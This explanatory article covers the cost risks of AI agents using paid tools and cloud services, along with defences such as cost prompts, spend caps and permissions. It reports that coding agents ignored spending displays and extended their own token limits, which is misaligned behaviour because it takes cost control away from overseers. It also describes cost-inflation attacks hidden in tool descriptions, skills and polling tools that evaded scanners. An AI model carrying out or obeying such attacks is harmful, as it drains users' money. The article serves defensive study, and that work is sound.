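Few developers have built such protections into their software. Zhang and colleagues read the full code of 95 randomly chosen public repositories for MCP servers and connection software, and found at least one of the four kinds of limit in 17 (18%). Only one repository limited cost, and none had all four limits. Agents that use the other 78 may still be protected, because a company can set limits in its host or deployment settings, which the audit did not cover. When Zhang and colleagues reported the risk to the maintainers of MCP's Python toolkit, they replied that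 the host is responsible for limiting what goes back to the model. An approver should therefore check the host for limits and not assume that the tool has any.

The host's limits also give the approver a highest cost. Suppose the host allows 20 model calls and results of up to 10,000 tokens, and the opening prompt has 1,000 tokens. The most input the task could use is:

20 × 1,000 + 190 × 10,000 = 1,920,000 tokens

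At $4 per million tokens, that costs $7.68, about 50 times the 16 cents for short results. The model's answers add to this, both as output and as part of the history. Cutting the maximum result to 2,000 tokens reduces the $7.68 to $1.60.

### Other attacks on agents

Three more studies report large increases, but each measures something different:

- Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, counted output tokens in a simulator and found up to 658 times the normal number.
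- Yu, Mamo and colleagues (2026), in *OverServe*, counted tool calls or API requests and found up to 94 times the normal number.
- Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Clawdrain*, counted input tokens in a real agent program and found up to 16 times the normal number.

Zhou and colleagues changed the text that an MCP tool shows to the agent, so that the agent has to go through several steps, writing a long piece of text at each one, before the tool returns the correct result. In the most extreme case, Mistral Large wrote an average of 57,255 tokens per request instead of 87. At Gemini 4 Argon's price of $20 per million output tokens, that output would cost $1.15 instead of 0.2 cents. The increase is so large partly because the normal answer is so short. These costs exclude input tokens, which the customer would also pay for.

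The attack is hard to spot because the agents usually still complete the task. Zhou and colleagues ran safety models on the full record of each session, and the models flagged fewer than 3% of the attacks. These models screen for harmful content, and a long list of meaningless text doesn't count as that. Caps on tokens and tool calls limited the cost but often did not prevent the attack, since the agent could still waste most of what the cap allowed.

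Dong and colleagues tested a similar attack on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. They hid it in a skill, a set of instructions that a user can install to teach the agent a new task. These are the costs of one request at the strongest setting, at list prices from July 2026:

| Model | Normal cost | Cost under attack | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $0.019 | $0.286 | 14.8 times |
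| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $0.187 | $1.011 | 5.4 times |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $0.008 | $0.023 | 2.9 times |

The costs do not include discounts for cached text, so they are upper limits. Claude also failed to return the right result at this setting, which means that the user would have paid a dollar for nothing. (An earlier version of the study gave an increase of six to seven times in tokens, and other papers still cite it.)

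These ratios are much lower than in the simulator partly because a real agent sends its instructions, tool descriptions and installed skills with every request. Even a normal request used between 13,000 and 61,000 input tokens, so the same extra work adds less in proportion. Another reason is that Gemini and DeepSeek wrote small scripts to produce the text that the skill demanded, which kept their output short. They still had to send the growing history back and forth, so the attack cost money anyway.

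Yu and colleagues describe an attack by a customer on a company that sells software by subscription and includes an agent in the price. The customer pays a fixed fee, but the company pays for every model call, so the customer can cause a loss without stealing anything.

The customer supplies a tool that reports whether a background process, such as updating a staff directory, has finished. The customer then asks the agent to do an ordinary task, such as creating a chat channel, and to confirm that the directory is up to date before it stops. The tool's reports are accurate, but on a busy system new updates keep arriving, so the directory is never quite up to date and the agent keeps checking after it has created the channel. In one test, the agent made 200 tool calls instead of five and stopped only because it had reached its limit.

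The tool and the request each look harmless when reviewed separately. The agent never used the tool without the request, and it stopped after seven calls when the tool was missing. With both, it made five calls when no updates were arriving and 40, the most it could make, when they were. Five scanners, some of them commercial, flagged none of the 22 tools that Yu and colleagues tried, although the most sensitive of four research methods flagged six.

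The updates in these tests came from a simulation, and the 94-fold figure is the highest for any model and task. In a direct comparison with other attacks, the median increase in tokens was 8.7-fold. If the tool itself charges for each request, those charges rise too. AWS charges 10 cents for a Reachability Analyzer check, so 200 calls would cost $20 instead of 50 cents for five.

With a small change to the stopping condition, the agent only had to wait for the updates that were already there at its first check. It then finished after 22 calls, even though newer updates were still arriving. If a task ends when "everything" has finished, an approver can ask for a fixed cutoff or a maximum number of checks.

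### What the approver of the first call can detect

Some warning signs are there before the agent makes its first call. An approver can check:

- who publishes the tool or skill, and whether the task needs it at all
- whether its description demands extra steps, repeated checks or calls to other tools before it gives a result
- whether the task has a stopping condition that may never come true
- whether the call creates a key with more access than the task requires, or something that anyone on the internet can use
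- whether the host limits the size of results, the number of calls and the spending

An agent can't tell from its first request to a document search whether the service will return 100 tokens or 10,000. Months of safe use don't guarantee that a tool will stay safe. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) points out that the operator of an MCP server can change its behaviour after users have come to trust it, and that MCP has no built-in way to tie an approval to one version of a tool's description. The attack that Zhang and colleagues studied works without changing the description.

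Approving each call separately gives a person more chances to notice an attack. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) describes a tool whose instructions make the agent invalidate its own database connection every time it opens one. Somebody can step in between failed attempts if the agent makes one call at a time, but an agent that writes and runs code automatically can keep rewriting the code and failing without anybody seeing an approval prompt.

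How much the approver can see also depends on the program. Dong and colleagues note that a chat window may show the repeated calls, while a terminal may show only short progress messages and a scheduled task may show nothing while it runs. An approval prompt that lists the number of earlier calls to the same tool and the tokens used so far would make the pattern visible in all three. Someone asked to approve a tenth page of search results could then check the first nine before paying for another.

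## Telling the approver what a call will cost

An estimate helps only if the approver sees it before answering the prompt. Suppose the agent from the estimating example wants to create its web server and database for the two-week test, and has put both in a template. A host that shows only the tool's inputs would display something like this:

```text
The agent wants to use the tool aws_call

service:    cloudformation
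operation:  create-stack
params:     StackName shop-test
            TemplateBody (64 lines, click to expand)

Allow       Deny
```

A stack is AWS's name for the resources that one template creates. An approver who opens all 64 lines will find two server types but no price. With a cost statement, the same request could look like this:

```text
The agent wants to create a web server and a database on AWS
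(tool aws_call, create-stack, stack name shop-test)

The call is expected to cost a total of $81 for two weeks if the site sends 230 GB. If left running, it would cost $187 a month if the site sends 500 GB a month. The upper limit is about $15,000 a month, calculated from the server's top speed, as no limit was found in the account.

Type of charge     Recurring, until someone deletes the stack
Rate               $0.21 an hour, plus $0.09 per GB sent out
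                   after the first 100 GB each month
Account            shop-dev, billed to the company's main account
Commitment         None, can be deleted at any time
Also created       1 public address, 2 disks of 20 GiB
Spent so far       $2.40 on model tokens, no other stacks
Prices from        Holori and Bytebase, July 2026, not yet
                   checked against AWS
Unknown            Traffic; heavy processor use (up to $118 a
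                   month more); whether a backup stays behind

Allow       Deny
```

The account name and the $2.40 are invented, and the other amounts come from the earlier estimate. The three totals are at the top because they are most likely to change the approver's answer. Here the approver might ask the agent to check the prices with AWS and limit the traffic before trying again.

### What each line is for

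| Item | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| Expected total | Allowing a large cost because the hourly rate looks small |
| Total if left running | Assuming that the charges end when the test does |
| Upper limit and what enforces it | Treating the expected total as a maximum |
| One-off or recurring | Taking $94 a month for a single payment of $94 |
| Rate | Having to start again when the planned duration changes |
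| Account that pays | Charging an experiment to a customer or another team |
| Commitment and cancellation terms | Buying a year of something needed for two weeks |
| Companion resources | Deleting the server later and still paying for its address |
| Spending so far in the task | Allowing a tenth copy because each copy is cheap |
| Source and date of the price | Relying on an old price or one for another region |
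| What is unknown | Reading a missing figure as zero |

The upper limit is the easiest line to get wrong. "Budget: $200" could mean an instruction in the agent's prompt, a budget alert that sends an email, or a spend cap that blocks further use. Only the spend cap limits the cost, so the statement should include the mechanism and list the upper limit as "none found" if there is no cap.

The account that will pay for a call is sometimes easy to look up. Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference* describes a tool that returns the billing account linked to a project and whether that account is open. A project without an open billing account can't use paid services, so an agent can't incur charges there.

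Eleven lines would be too many for a small call, and people would probably stop reading them. The BigQuery example from the estimating section needs only this:

```text
$4.88 expected, $5.49 at most (BigQuery rejects the query
above 900 GiB). Charged once to the project "shop".
Google's price page, checked today.
```

The short version works because the charge ends with the query and BigQuery enforces the limit. A call that creates something or commits the customer to a term needs the longer version.

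### Hints that leave out the cost

MCP lets developers attach four hints to a tool, which a host can use to decide whether to ask for approval:

- **Read-only:** the tool doesn't change anything in its environment.
- **Destructive:** the tool may delete or overwrite things, and not just add them.
- **Idempotent:** repeating the call with the same arguments has no further effect.
- **Open-world:** the tool deals with outside parties, as a web search does.

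None of them concerns money, so a tool can have accurate hints and still start a charge. These are the hints on four of Google's tools:

| Tool | Read-only | Destructive | Idempotent | What the customer pays for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigQuery `execute_sql_readonly` | Yes | No | Yes | The query |
| Cloud SQL `create_instance` | No | No | No | A database server and its disk |
| AlloyDB `create_instance` | No | No | Yes | A database server, by default with 4 processors |
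| Compute Engine `create_instance` | No | Yes | No | A server |

A BigQuery query that only reads data is correctly marked read-only, although Google Cloud charges the project for it. The protocol's maintainers say a host might, for example, skip the confirmation for a read-only tool. A host that did so would run the $25 query from the estimating section without asking anyone. The maintainers also describe idempotent tools as safe to retry, but Google may charge for the retries.

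Creating a database is not destructive, because it only adds something. Creating a server isn't destructive by that definition either, yet Google Cloud marks its tool for creating one as destructive. A host that warns only about destructive tools would therefore warn before creating a small server but not before creating a database.

A fifth hint, "costs money", would help a little. Hosts should not rely on hints from servers they don't trust, and a dishonest server could claim that its tool is free. But a server has little reason to claim falsely that its tool costs money, so a host could believe that hint even from a server it doesn't trust. Hosts would also have to show the hint to the approver. In March 2026, according to Model Context Protocol, no host showed the existing hints in its approval prompts.

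Developers can already add private fields to a tool's definition, in a part called `_meta`. Context, a marketplace for MCP tools, uses one to list a price per call in dollars. Developers can call a tool directly only if it has that price, which gives the seller a reason to fill it in. However, a host that doesn't recognize the field will ignore it. A fixed price also can't give the cost of calling a tool such as `aws_call`, which depends on the request.

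### The tools/resolve proposal

*SEP-1862* (SamMorrowDrums, 2025) proposed a way for hints to depend on the arguments of a call. Sam Morrow of GitHub, who wrote it and helps lead the MCP interest group on such hints, gives the example of a tool named `manage_files` that can both read and delete files. The tool's fixed definition has to mark it as destructive, so users get warnings even when a call would only read files.

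Under the proposal, the host would first send the tool's name and the intended arguments to the server in a request called `tools/resolve`. The server would return a definition that fits those arguments, such as one marked "read-only" for reading a file. The host would then decide whether to ask the user.

The same exchange could return a price. For example, the server behind `aws_call` could return "free" for a request to list servers and "$0.0209 an hour" for a request to create a t3.small. The proposal mentions cost estimates that vary with the arguments as a possible later use, but explicitly leaves them out of scope.

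The proposal has had a sponsor and been a draft since February 2026. The July version of MCP does not include it. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists neither `tools/resolve` nor a cost field. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* (April 2026) lists as an open question whether hints should be able to change from call to call.

Even if MCP adopts the draft, the host might not request the price. The draft lets hosts skip the exchange when fixed hints are good enough, which Morrow says means when the host wasn't going to prompt the user anyway. A host that approves every call automatically would therefore never receive the prices. Morrow acknowledges that hosts should always make the request if the exchange later carries information they need to act on.

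A tool developer who doesn't want to wait can use a feature of the July version. A server may answer a tool call by asking for more input, and the host then repeats the call with the user's reply. Model Context Protocol gives the example of asking for a username, but a server could ask about a price in the same way:

```json
{
  "resultType": "input_required",
  "inputRequests": {
    "cost": {
      "method": "elicitation/create",
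      "params": {
        "mode": "form",
        "message": "This database server costs about $94 a month until you delete it. Create it?",
        "requestedSchema": {
          "type": "object",
          "properties": { "confirm": { "type": "boolean" } }
        }
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The server must not create anything before the reply arrives. The question comes after the approver has allowed the call, so it adds a second prompt. The question protects the user only if the host passes it to a person.

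### How cloud tools handle cost today

Supabase, a company that hosts databases, requires a cost confirmation before an agent can create a project or a branch (a copy of a project for development). Supabase describes these steps:

1. The agent calls `get_cost` and tells the user the result.
2. The agent calls `confirm_cost`, which the user has to accept.
3. The agent passes the resulting confirmation ID to `create_project` or `create_branch`, which return an error without it.

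According to *Supabase Project Management*, a guide for agents, the `confirm_cost` call contains the resource type, the amount and how often the charge recurs. Any host that shows a tool's inputs will therefore show the price, with no change to MCP. The Supabase connector for Claude also includes these tools, according to Claude's *Supabase* page.

This covers the expected cost and whether it recurs, but not the upper limit, the spending so far or the source of the price. It also depends on the host, because if the user has permanently approved `confirm_cost`, or the host never prompts for approval, the agent can obtain the ID without anyone seeing the amount. The server cannot detect whether anyone saw it.

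Google's tools show the approver less. Google Cloud's *MCP Reference* says that Cloud SQL's `create_instance` tool uses a standard development setup, with a 100 GB disk and the Enterprise Plus edition, unless the request specifies another. The development preset in a related Google tool has two processors and 16 GiB of memory. Someone approving a `create_instance` call may see little more than a project and a name for the database, and the tool's description contains no price.

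The descriptions do include instructions to get the user's confirmation before a change that could restart a database, and to confirm the parameters with the user before restoring a backup. Google could add a similar instruction about cost, but it would be weaker than Supabase's check because the call would still work if the agent ignored the instruction.

BigQuery's tools come closer to a usable estimate, because the agent can request a dry run through the same tool that runs the query. *bq-readonly-mcp*, a small independent tool server, automatically does a dry run before each query and refuses the query if it would read more than a set amount of data. It also sets that limit on the query itself, in case the estimate is wrong.

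### Payment protocols that state a price first

In x402, a seller states the price before it delivers anything. The name comes from 402, the web's status code for "Payment Required". When an agent's software requests a paid page or API, the seller replies with that code and a price. The software then repeats the request with a signed payment. This is part of a sample quote from x402's *Payment Schemes*:

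```json
{
  "scheme": "exact",
  "network": "eip155:84532",
  "amount": "1000",
  "maxTimeoutSeconds": 60
}
```

USDC is a digital currency tied to the dollar, and the quote is in millionths of one USDC. The price is therefore a tenth of a cent, not $1,000, and a host has to convert the number before showing it to anyone.

In x402, the "exact" scheme charges a fixed price. The "upto" scheme is for requests whose cost depends on use. The buyer authorises a maximum and the seller charges the actual amount. In an example from Base, a payment network, the buyer authorises $0.10 and pays $0.04. The "upto" scheme suits calls to a language model, because the caller can limit the length of the answer.

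One authorisation can also cover many payments. In *Sign once, settle many times with x402*, Verges describes a version in which a user authorises $1 and the software makes up to 100 payments of $0.01. The user approves once for a whole chat session, and the total can't exceed $1.

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is for purchases from merchants. It uses mandates, which are signed records of what a user has allowed an agent to buy and pay. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two modes. If the user is present, they see the final purchase and approve it. If the user will be absent, they approve conditions in advance, and the agent can complete a purchase that meets them. According to Eco, a payments company, the conditions can include a budget, an amount range, permitted payees, a date range and rules for recurring payments.

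AP2 would suit domain registration, because the price and term are known at the time of purchase. It would also suit Shield Advanced, where the mandate could state the $3,000 monthly fee and the one-year commitment, neither of which appears in the AWS call.

Neither protocol suits a NAT gateway as AWS sells it, because nobody can quote a total in advance. A maximum helps only if the provider removes the gateway when the charges reach it. Otherwise the hourly charges continue on the customer's account, outside the payment the user authorised.

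A provider could solve this by selling the gateway for a fixed period. At Ohio prices, a gateway and its address cost $1.20 for 24 hours, excluding traffic charges. If the provider deleted both after a day unless the agent paid again, an "exact" quote would work, and a forgotten gateway would cost $1.20 instead of $36 a month. But a missed payment would cut off a system that people still need.

### Who should state the cost

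No single party has all the information needed to estimate the cost. The cloud provider has the current prices and the account's discounts, but it doesn't know how long the agent will need a server. The agent has the plan, but Bai and colleagues found that agents tend to underestimate token use. An attacker can also influence an agent through the text that tools return. The agent may also have an interest in getting its request approved, at least in the sense that it can't finish the task otherwise.

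Only the developer of a tool such as `send_report` knows which paid calls it makes, but a developer who earns money from each call has a reason to make the price look low. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, part of the documentation for its official C# toolkit, warns hosts never to base decisions about using a tool on hints from untrusted servers. Prices from such servers deserve the same caution.

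The host is the best place to put the cost statement together because it has the exact parameters and the history of the task, and it displays the approval prompt. It can get the prices from the provider, do the arithmetic with ordinary code, and add the agent's assumptions about duration and traffic. It should label those assumptions, for example "the agent expects 230 GB", so that the approver knows which figures are the agent's guesses.

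AP2 similarly requires the screen on which a user gives consent to run on ordinary, predictable code, without any language model. The merchant also signs the final purchase, and the mandate contains a digital fingerprint of it. If the agent changed the price or swapped the goods, the fingerprint would no longer match.

A host can tie approvals to requests in the same way without a payment protocol. It stores the parameters and cost the approver saw, and compares them with the call just before sending it. If the agent has changed the server type or the price has gone up, the host asks again. For a template, the host needs to store the whole text, because the agent could change one server to ten without changing the stack's name.

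### Asking every time or only sometimes

No published study appears to have tested how cost information affects people's decisions about agents' calls, so it is unknown whether approvers would catch more of the expensive mistakes with a full cost statement than with a single figure, or how soon they would stop reading either. A company could test this by asking staff to approve or reject recorded requests, some of them for servers eight times larger than needed, and comparing their decisions with and without a cost statement.

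Until then, the choice rests mainly on arithmetic and on experience with other prompts. Asking about every call gives the approver the most chances to notice a problem but also produces the most prompts about trivial amounts. `tools/resolve` is meant partly to reduce unnecessary prompts. Protections that users must switch on may not reach many of them. According to Model Context Protocol, only about 17% of users turn on the read-only mode of GitHub's tools. A host should therefore have some cost rule on by default.

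A simple threshold, such as asking about any call over $5, fails in two common situations. Creating a NAT gateway costs 5 cents in the first hour, including its address, so it passes unless the host looks at the monthly cost. And the ledger agent's calls cost at most $3.33 each on average, so a $5 threshold might have let through all 15,000. A better rule would ask for approval if any of these is true:

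- The expected total is over $5.
- The cost if left running is over $20 a month.
- The calls since the last approval add up to more than $20.
- The call includes a commitment or an automatic renewal.
- The host can't work out a price.

The amounts are only examples. With these, the $4.88 database query would run four times without a prompt, and the host would ask before the fifth. The ledger agent, at $3.33 a call, would have had to stop before its seventh. The NAT gateway and the Shield Advanced subscription would need approval straight away.

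The running total also stops an agent from avoiding the threshold by splitting a job into smaller calls. The total has to include calls made by any other agents it starts, or the agent could avoid the threshold by splitting the job among them.

For longer tasks, the approver can approve a budget instead. The agent then works without cost prompts until a call would push the total over budget. This suits tasks made up of many small, similar calls, such as sorting records with a language model. It also lets the approver consider the cost of the whole task once, instead of judging each call separately.

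The host has to count future charges against the budget as well as past ones. The web server and database from the beginning of this section cost about 21 cents an hour before traffic. An agent that created ten copies would have spent only about $2 after an hour, but the copies would cost more than $1,500 a month. If the host instead set aside the expected $81 for each copy, a $100 budget would cover one, and the agent would have to ask before creating another. This rule would have caught the kind of duplication in the DN42 case.

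An amount alone is a loose permission, because an agent could spend $100 on almost anything. The conditions in AP2 mandates are a useful model for a tighter one:

```text
Task:        two-week test of the shop website
Budget:      $100, including resources until their removal
Allowed:     one web server and one database, Northern Virginia
Not allowed: subscriptions, reservations, new API keys
Ends:        19 December 2026
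```

AP2 also tries to prevent an agent from using one set of conditions for several purchases. The agent may present them again only if the earlier attempt was rejected. A host could treat permission for "one web server" the same way and count it as used once the server exists.

The end date applies to the permission, so the server will keep running after 19 December unless something removes it. The host should ask for approval again on that day if the server still exists. A budget that only the agent tracks is only an instruction, so it also needs a limit enforced outside the agent.

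The host should ask the approver before the agent starts a step that would exceed the remaining budget. The prompt should show what the agent has finished, what remains, and a new estimate of the total based on the actual cost so far. If the agent has used $90 of $100 to process 30% of the records, the full job will cost about $300, and the approver can decide whether it is still worth doing.

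## Setting limits that stop the spending

Suppose an approver allows an agent to spend $100, and its AWS account has a budget alert at $100. When the agent passes that amount, AWS eventually sends an email, but the agent keeps spending. A spend cap would block further use, and a permission or quota could block a call before it costs anything.

Telling an agent its budget isn't enough to limit its spending. Ramp Labs, the research group of an expense-software company, found that coding agents ignored displays of how much they had spent. When the researchers made an agent choose between stopping at its token limit and extending the limit, with extension as the default, it extended the limit 97% of the time.

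### How late a budget alert arrives

AWS updates its budget information up to three times a day, usually 8 to 12 hours apart, and warns that customers may pass their threshold before it can notify them. The underlying cost data can be up to 24 hours old. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* page says that actual costs are typically available within a day but sometimes take longer. Cloudaware's *Data Health & Freshness* says that Microsoft Azure's cost exports usually update daily. Those exports are billing data files, so Azure's budget alerts may follow a different schedule.

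The spending by the time an alert arrives is:

spending at the alert = alert threshold + hourly spending × billing lag

An agent that spends $500 an hour adds the following amounts during the delay:

| Delay | Where it occurs | Spending during the delay |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | Gemini caps set in Google AI Studio | $83 |
| 1 hour | Fastest budget setting at Snowflake, a data platform | $500 |
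| 12 hours | Longest usual gap between AWS budget updates | $6,000 |
| 24 hours | Upper end for AWS cost data | $12,000 |

Faster reporting can cost more. Snowflake's *Cost management — Updating budgets more frequently* (2025) notes that the one-hour update setting increases the budget's own computing costs.

Someone also has to read the alert. If it arrives at midnight on Saturday and nobody reads it until 9 a.m. on Monday, the agent spends another $16,500.

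An alert works better when spending is slow. The web server in the estimating example could run up at most about $21 an hour in traffic charges. With a $100 threshold and a 24-hour lag, the alert would arrive after about $600 of spending, which is annoying but probably not ruinous. An approver can check whether an alert is enough by dividing the acceptable overrun by the lag. For a $1,000 overrun and a 24-hour lag, an alert is not enough if the agent could spend more than about $42 an hour.

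AWS can also send an alert when it forecasts that spending will pass the threshold. This helps when someone forgets to shut down a server, but the forecast can't account for a sudden rise that hasn't yet reached the cost data.

### Anomaly detection and the $30,141 Bedrock bill

Anomaly detection compares an account's spending with its usual pattern and sends an alert when the difference is large. A reader of The Register relied on it in April 2026 and still received a $30,141.33 bill for using Claude on Bedrock. *Bedrock and a hard place* (Speed, 2026) reports that the customer had set up AWS's detector 33 days before first using Bedrock. The customer had chosen to monitor all AWS services, and the detector was supposed to send an alert if spending rose by at least $100 and at least 40%.

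But AWS sold Claude through AWS Marketplace, its shop for other companies' products, and the detector did not cover Marketplace charges. AWS documented this exclusion, but a customer using Claude through an AWS service had little reason to look for it. Credits also hid the problem by covering the first $8,026.54. AWS sent no notice when the credits ran out, and the customer learned of the charges from the invoice.

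AWS told The Register that its budgets did cover Marketplace spending, so a simple budget alert could have warned the customer when the more sophisticated tool did not. AWS lets customers choose whether a budget includes credits. An agent's budget should exclude them, so that it counts usage from the first dollar even if a credit pays for it.

On 19 August, AWS (2026) extended anomaly detection to Claude and other third-party models on Bedrock. Customers who use the standard monitor for AWS services don't have to change anything. But according to AWS, the detector can still take up to 24 hours to detect unusual spending, and it needs 10 days of usage history for a newly used service.

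The detector needs 10 days of history, which is a serious gap because agents often use a service for the first time. An agent that spends $50 an hour on a new service could spend $12,000 in that time, and by then the high spending may look normal. A fixed budget needs no history, so a new account should have one from the first day.

Google has a faster detector for some AI and serverless products. Nambi says it uses early cost signals instead of waiting for the final figures. It also bases expected costs on the project's history, so it has little to compare against when a project is new.

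### Spend caps on Google Cloud and AWS

Google Cloud and AWS both introduced spend caps in 2026. Google opened a public preview in July, and InfoQ's *Google Cloud Spend Caps Reach General Availability with API and Monthly Resets* (2026) reported the full release in November. AWS announced its version, called spend limits, in September, but is still releasing it to a limited number of customers. That is why Convective, a consultancy, could still publish *How to Cap AWS Spending When AWS Has No Hard Limit* on 4 December.

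| | Google Cloud spend cap | AWS spend limit |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Customers who buy directly from Google | Selected customers on the paid plan |
| What it covers | One service in one project | One project |
| Eligible services | Gemini API, Agent Platform, Cloud Run, Cloud Run functions | The project's resources in general |
| At the limit | Google blocks new use of that service | AWS pauses the project and stops its resources |
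| Spending during a delay | The customer pays | AWS describes the limit as the most the customer will pay |
| How service resumes | On the first of the next month, or when someone lifts the cap | When the customer raises the limit |

Agent Platform is the new name for Vertex AI, and Cloud Run runs customers' programs on demand. *Google Cloud Budget Spend Caps* (Aleinikov, 2026) also lists two services from Firebase, Google's platform for app developers, but Google's own page does not.

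Aleinikov points out that Google's caps leave out much of what an agent can buy, including virtual machines, BigQuery, managed databases and network gateways. A company that wants to cap all four eligible services in three projects needs 12 caps. At $100 a month each, they would allow $1,200 a month in total.

Google says a cap on AI services takes effect within minutes. Google calculates spending from list prices, without discounts or credits, so a customer with a large discount may reach the cap before their actual bill does. Requests already in progress still finish. Fixed fees also continue, so a customer who has committed to a certain amount of use pays for it even while the cap blocks it. Aleinikov suggests setting the cap at 80% to 90% of the amount that would really hurt, to allow for the delay.

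Lifting a cap removes the protection for the rest of the month unless the customer also raises the amount. Suppose an agent reaches a $200 cap on the 10th, and a colleague lifts it to get a prototype working again. If the agent is still in a loop, no cap will stop it until the next month. If nobody lifts the block, Google now removes it automatically on the first of the month, and an agent that nobody has repaired can then spend another $200. In the July preview, the block stayed until someone lifted it.

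AWS's limit covers more but can do more damage. It stops the whole project, and if the customer does nothing for 90 days, AWS permanently deletes the project's data. Customers can also turn on earlier measures:

- About seven days before the project would reach its limit, AWS blocks new resources.
- At about five days, it pauses idle resources.
- At about four days, it pauses the resources that cost the most.

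"Pausing" a resource sometimes means deleting it. AWS terminates an expensive server after saving copies of its disks, and it deletes reserved capacity for AI models on Bedrock. If that capacity served a model the customer had fine-tuned, the customer has to train the model again. An agent that spends $500 an hour would reach a $1,000 limit in two hours, so these measures would take effect too late to follow the intended order.

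AWS also requires the limit to be at least $20 or its own estimate of the project's likely spending, whichever is higher. A low limit is therefore easier to set before the agent begins, because a customer who waits until the agent has started twenty servers may have to stop some of them first.

Azure has long had a spending limit on subscriptions that include credit, such as free trials, but not on pay-as-you-go subscriptions. Approvers should assume an Azure budget only sends alerts unless they find otherwise in Microsoft's current documentation.

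### Caps for language models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all let customers limit spending on their model APIs, but the settings are easy to get wrong. Guildwise HQ's *Provider spend caps as the last brake for an AI agent team* (2026) summarises the rules at OpenAI and Anthropic. At OpenAI, a spend alert does not stop requests. The customer has to turn on a separate hard limit, which makes requests fail once recorded spending reaches it.

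Anthropic lets a customer cap spending for the whole organisation and for each workspace except the default one. An agent that uses a key from the default workspace can therefore spend up to the organisation's limit. The API for setting these limits takes amounts in cents, so a $500 limit is entered as 50000. Entering 500 sets a limit of $5, and the opposite mistake makes the limit a hundred times too high.

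Agents also need to recognise the error they get when they reach a spending limit. Anthropic returns error 400 for a limit that the customer set and 429 for the limit of the customer's usage tier. Many programs respond to a 429 by slowing down and retrying, but retrying does not help here until someone raises the limit or a new period starts. Guildwise HQ recommends that the agent stop, save its work and notify the person responsible.

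Stephen and Babar describe monthly spending caps that Gemini customers can set for each project in AI Studio. Spending stops about ten minutes after a project reaches its cap. The caps became available a month after the theft that cost a Mexican software firm $82,314. At the thief's rate of spending, ten minutes would have cost $286, so with a $250 cap the firm would have paid roughly $536 for the month.

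A provider can also withdraw a cap. OpenAI removed the hard limits from its API earlier in 2026 and restored them on 22 July, according to *Google shipped hard monthly spend caps for AI agents* (Baker, 2026). Anyone who relies on a cap should check from time to time that it still exists and is turned on.

### Limits that act before the money is spent

A spend cap depends on a measurement of past spending. Permissions do not, so billing lag can't delay them. This AWS policy lets an agent's account create only two types of server and blocks three calls that commit the customer to a payment:

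```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": "ec2:RunInstances",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:ec2:*:*:instance/*",
      "Condition": {
        "StringNotEquals": {
          "ec2:InstanceType": ["t3.small", "t4g.large"]
        }
      }
    },
    {
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": [
        "shield:CreateSubscription",
        "route53domains:RegisterDomain",
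        "ec2:PurchaseReservedInstancesOffering"
      ],
      "Resource": "*"
    }
  ]
}
```

With this policy, AWS would have refused the 48-processor machines in the DN42 case. But the policy does not limit the number of servers, and a hundred t4g.large servers would cost $6.72 an hour, or about $4,840 over 30 days. The policy also covers only the creation of servers, so an agent could create a small one, stop it and use a different call to change it to a larger type. It does not cover databases, which need their own rule.

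A similar policy can restrict the agent to particular models on Bedrock. That prevents it from switching to an expensive model, but doesn't limit how many prompts it sends to a cheap one.

**Quotas** limit how many resources an agent can use at once. AWS sets a separate quota for ordinary servers in each region, measured in virtual processors. The m8g servers from the DN42 case cost about 4.5 cents per processor per hour, so a quota of 32 processors would limit an agent to about $1.44 an hour for that type, or $1,034 over 30 days. An agent that can use ten regions could spend ten times as much, which is a good reason to block the regions it does not need. Aleinikov recommends setting a maximum number of copies for programs on Cloud Run. Server quotas do not limit traffic, storage or anything else the provider counts separately.

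**A separate account** keeps an agent's mistakes from affecting other work. InfoQ recommends giving each agent its own AWS account so that the company can apply strict policies to it without affecting anyone else. The account makes charges easier to trace but does not limit them. Linking it to other accounts in an organisation also ends its AWS free plan.

**Prepaid credit** can work as a cap if automatic top-up is off. In *A billing alert is not a spending limit*, Heaton (2026) recommends it for AI providers that offer no better limit. Once the credit is gone, the agent can't spend more with that provider, and neither can any other program that shares the balance. Promotional credit may not cap spending, since in the Bedrock case AWS began charging the customer when the credits ran out.

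**Expiry times** limit how long a charge can last. As in the DN42 case, an expiring key would leave existing servers running, so the server needs an expiry time too. An agent can create one that removes itself after two weeks:

```text
aws ec2 run-instances \
  --image-id ami-12345678 \
  --instance-type t3.small \
  --instance-initiated-shutdown-behavior terminate \
  --user-data file://expire.sh
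```

The file `expire.sh` runs when the server first starts, and contains a command to shut down after 20,160 minutes:

```text
#!/bin/bash
shutdown -P +20160
```

The third option makes the shutdown terminate the server instead of only stopping it. A restart cancels the timer, so a scheduled program outside the server is more reliable for anything expensive.

**Alerts on creation events** report an agent's actions rather than its spending. InfoQ suggests using AWS's CloudTrail log to send them for calls that create servers, apply templates or use a model. If an alert arrives after ten minutes and someone stops the agent an hour later, spending at $500 an hour comes to $583 instead of more than $12,000. But the log does not show prices, and people would ignore the alerts if every model request sent one. Alerts on creation also miss a sudden rise in traffic to an existing resource.

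Some products check the remaining money before each request. Braket, AWS's quantum computing service, compares the price of every new task for a quantum processor with what remains of the customer's limit. This works because the price is known in advance, so AWS can't do the same for a server without an end date. BigQuery's limit on the bytes a query may read works much like Braket's check, and a host can reserve tokens before each model call.

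### The case against hard stops

A cap can interrupt a service that people depend on. Vercel's *Spend Management* page describes a default setting that takes all of a team's live websites offline when the team reaches its spending limit. Visitors then see an error. Raising the limit does not bring the sites back, and someone has to resume each one separately. If a successful sale caused the higher bill, the cap stops the company from serving customers during the sale.

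In *We’re going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything*, software developer Willison (2026) proposes that providers turn on hard caps by default and let customers remove them by ticking a clearly worded box. Willison acknowledges that businesses don't want their applications to fail because of a budget, but expects most customers to prefer errors to a surprise bill of over $10,000.

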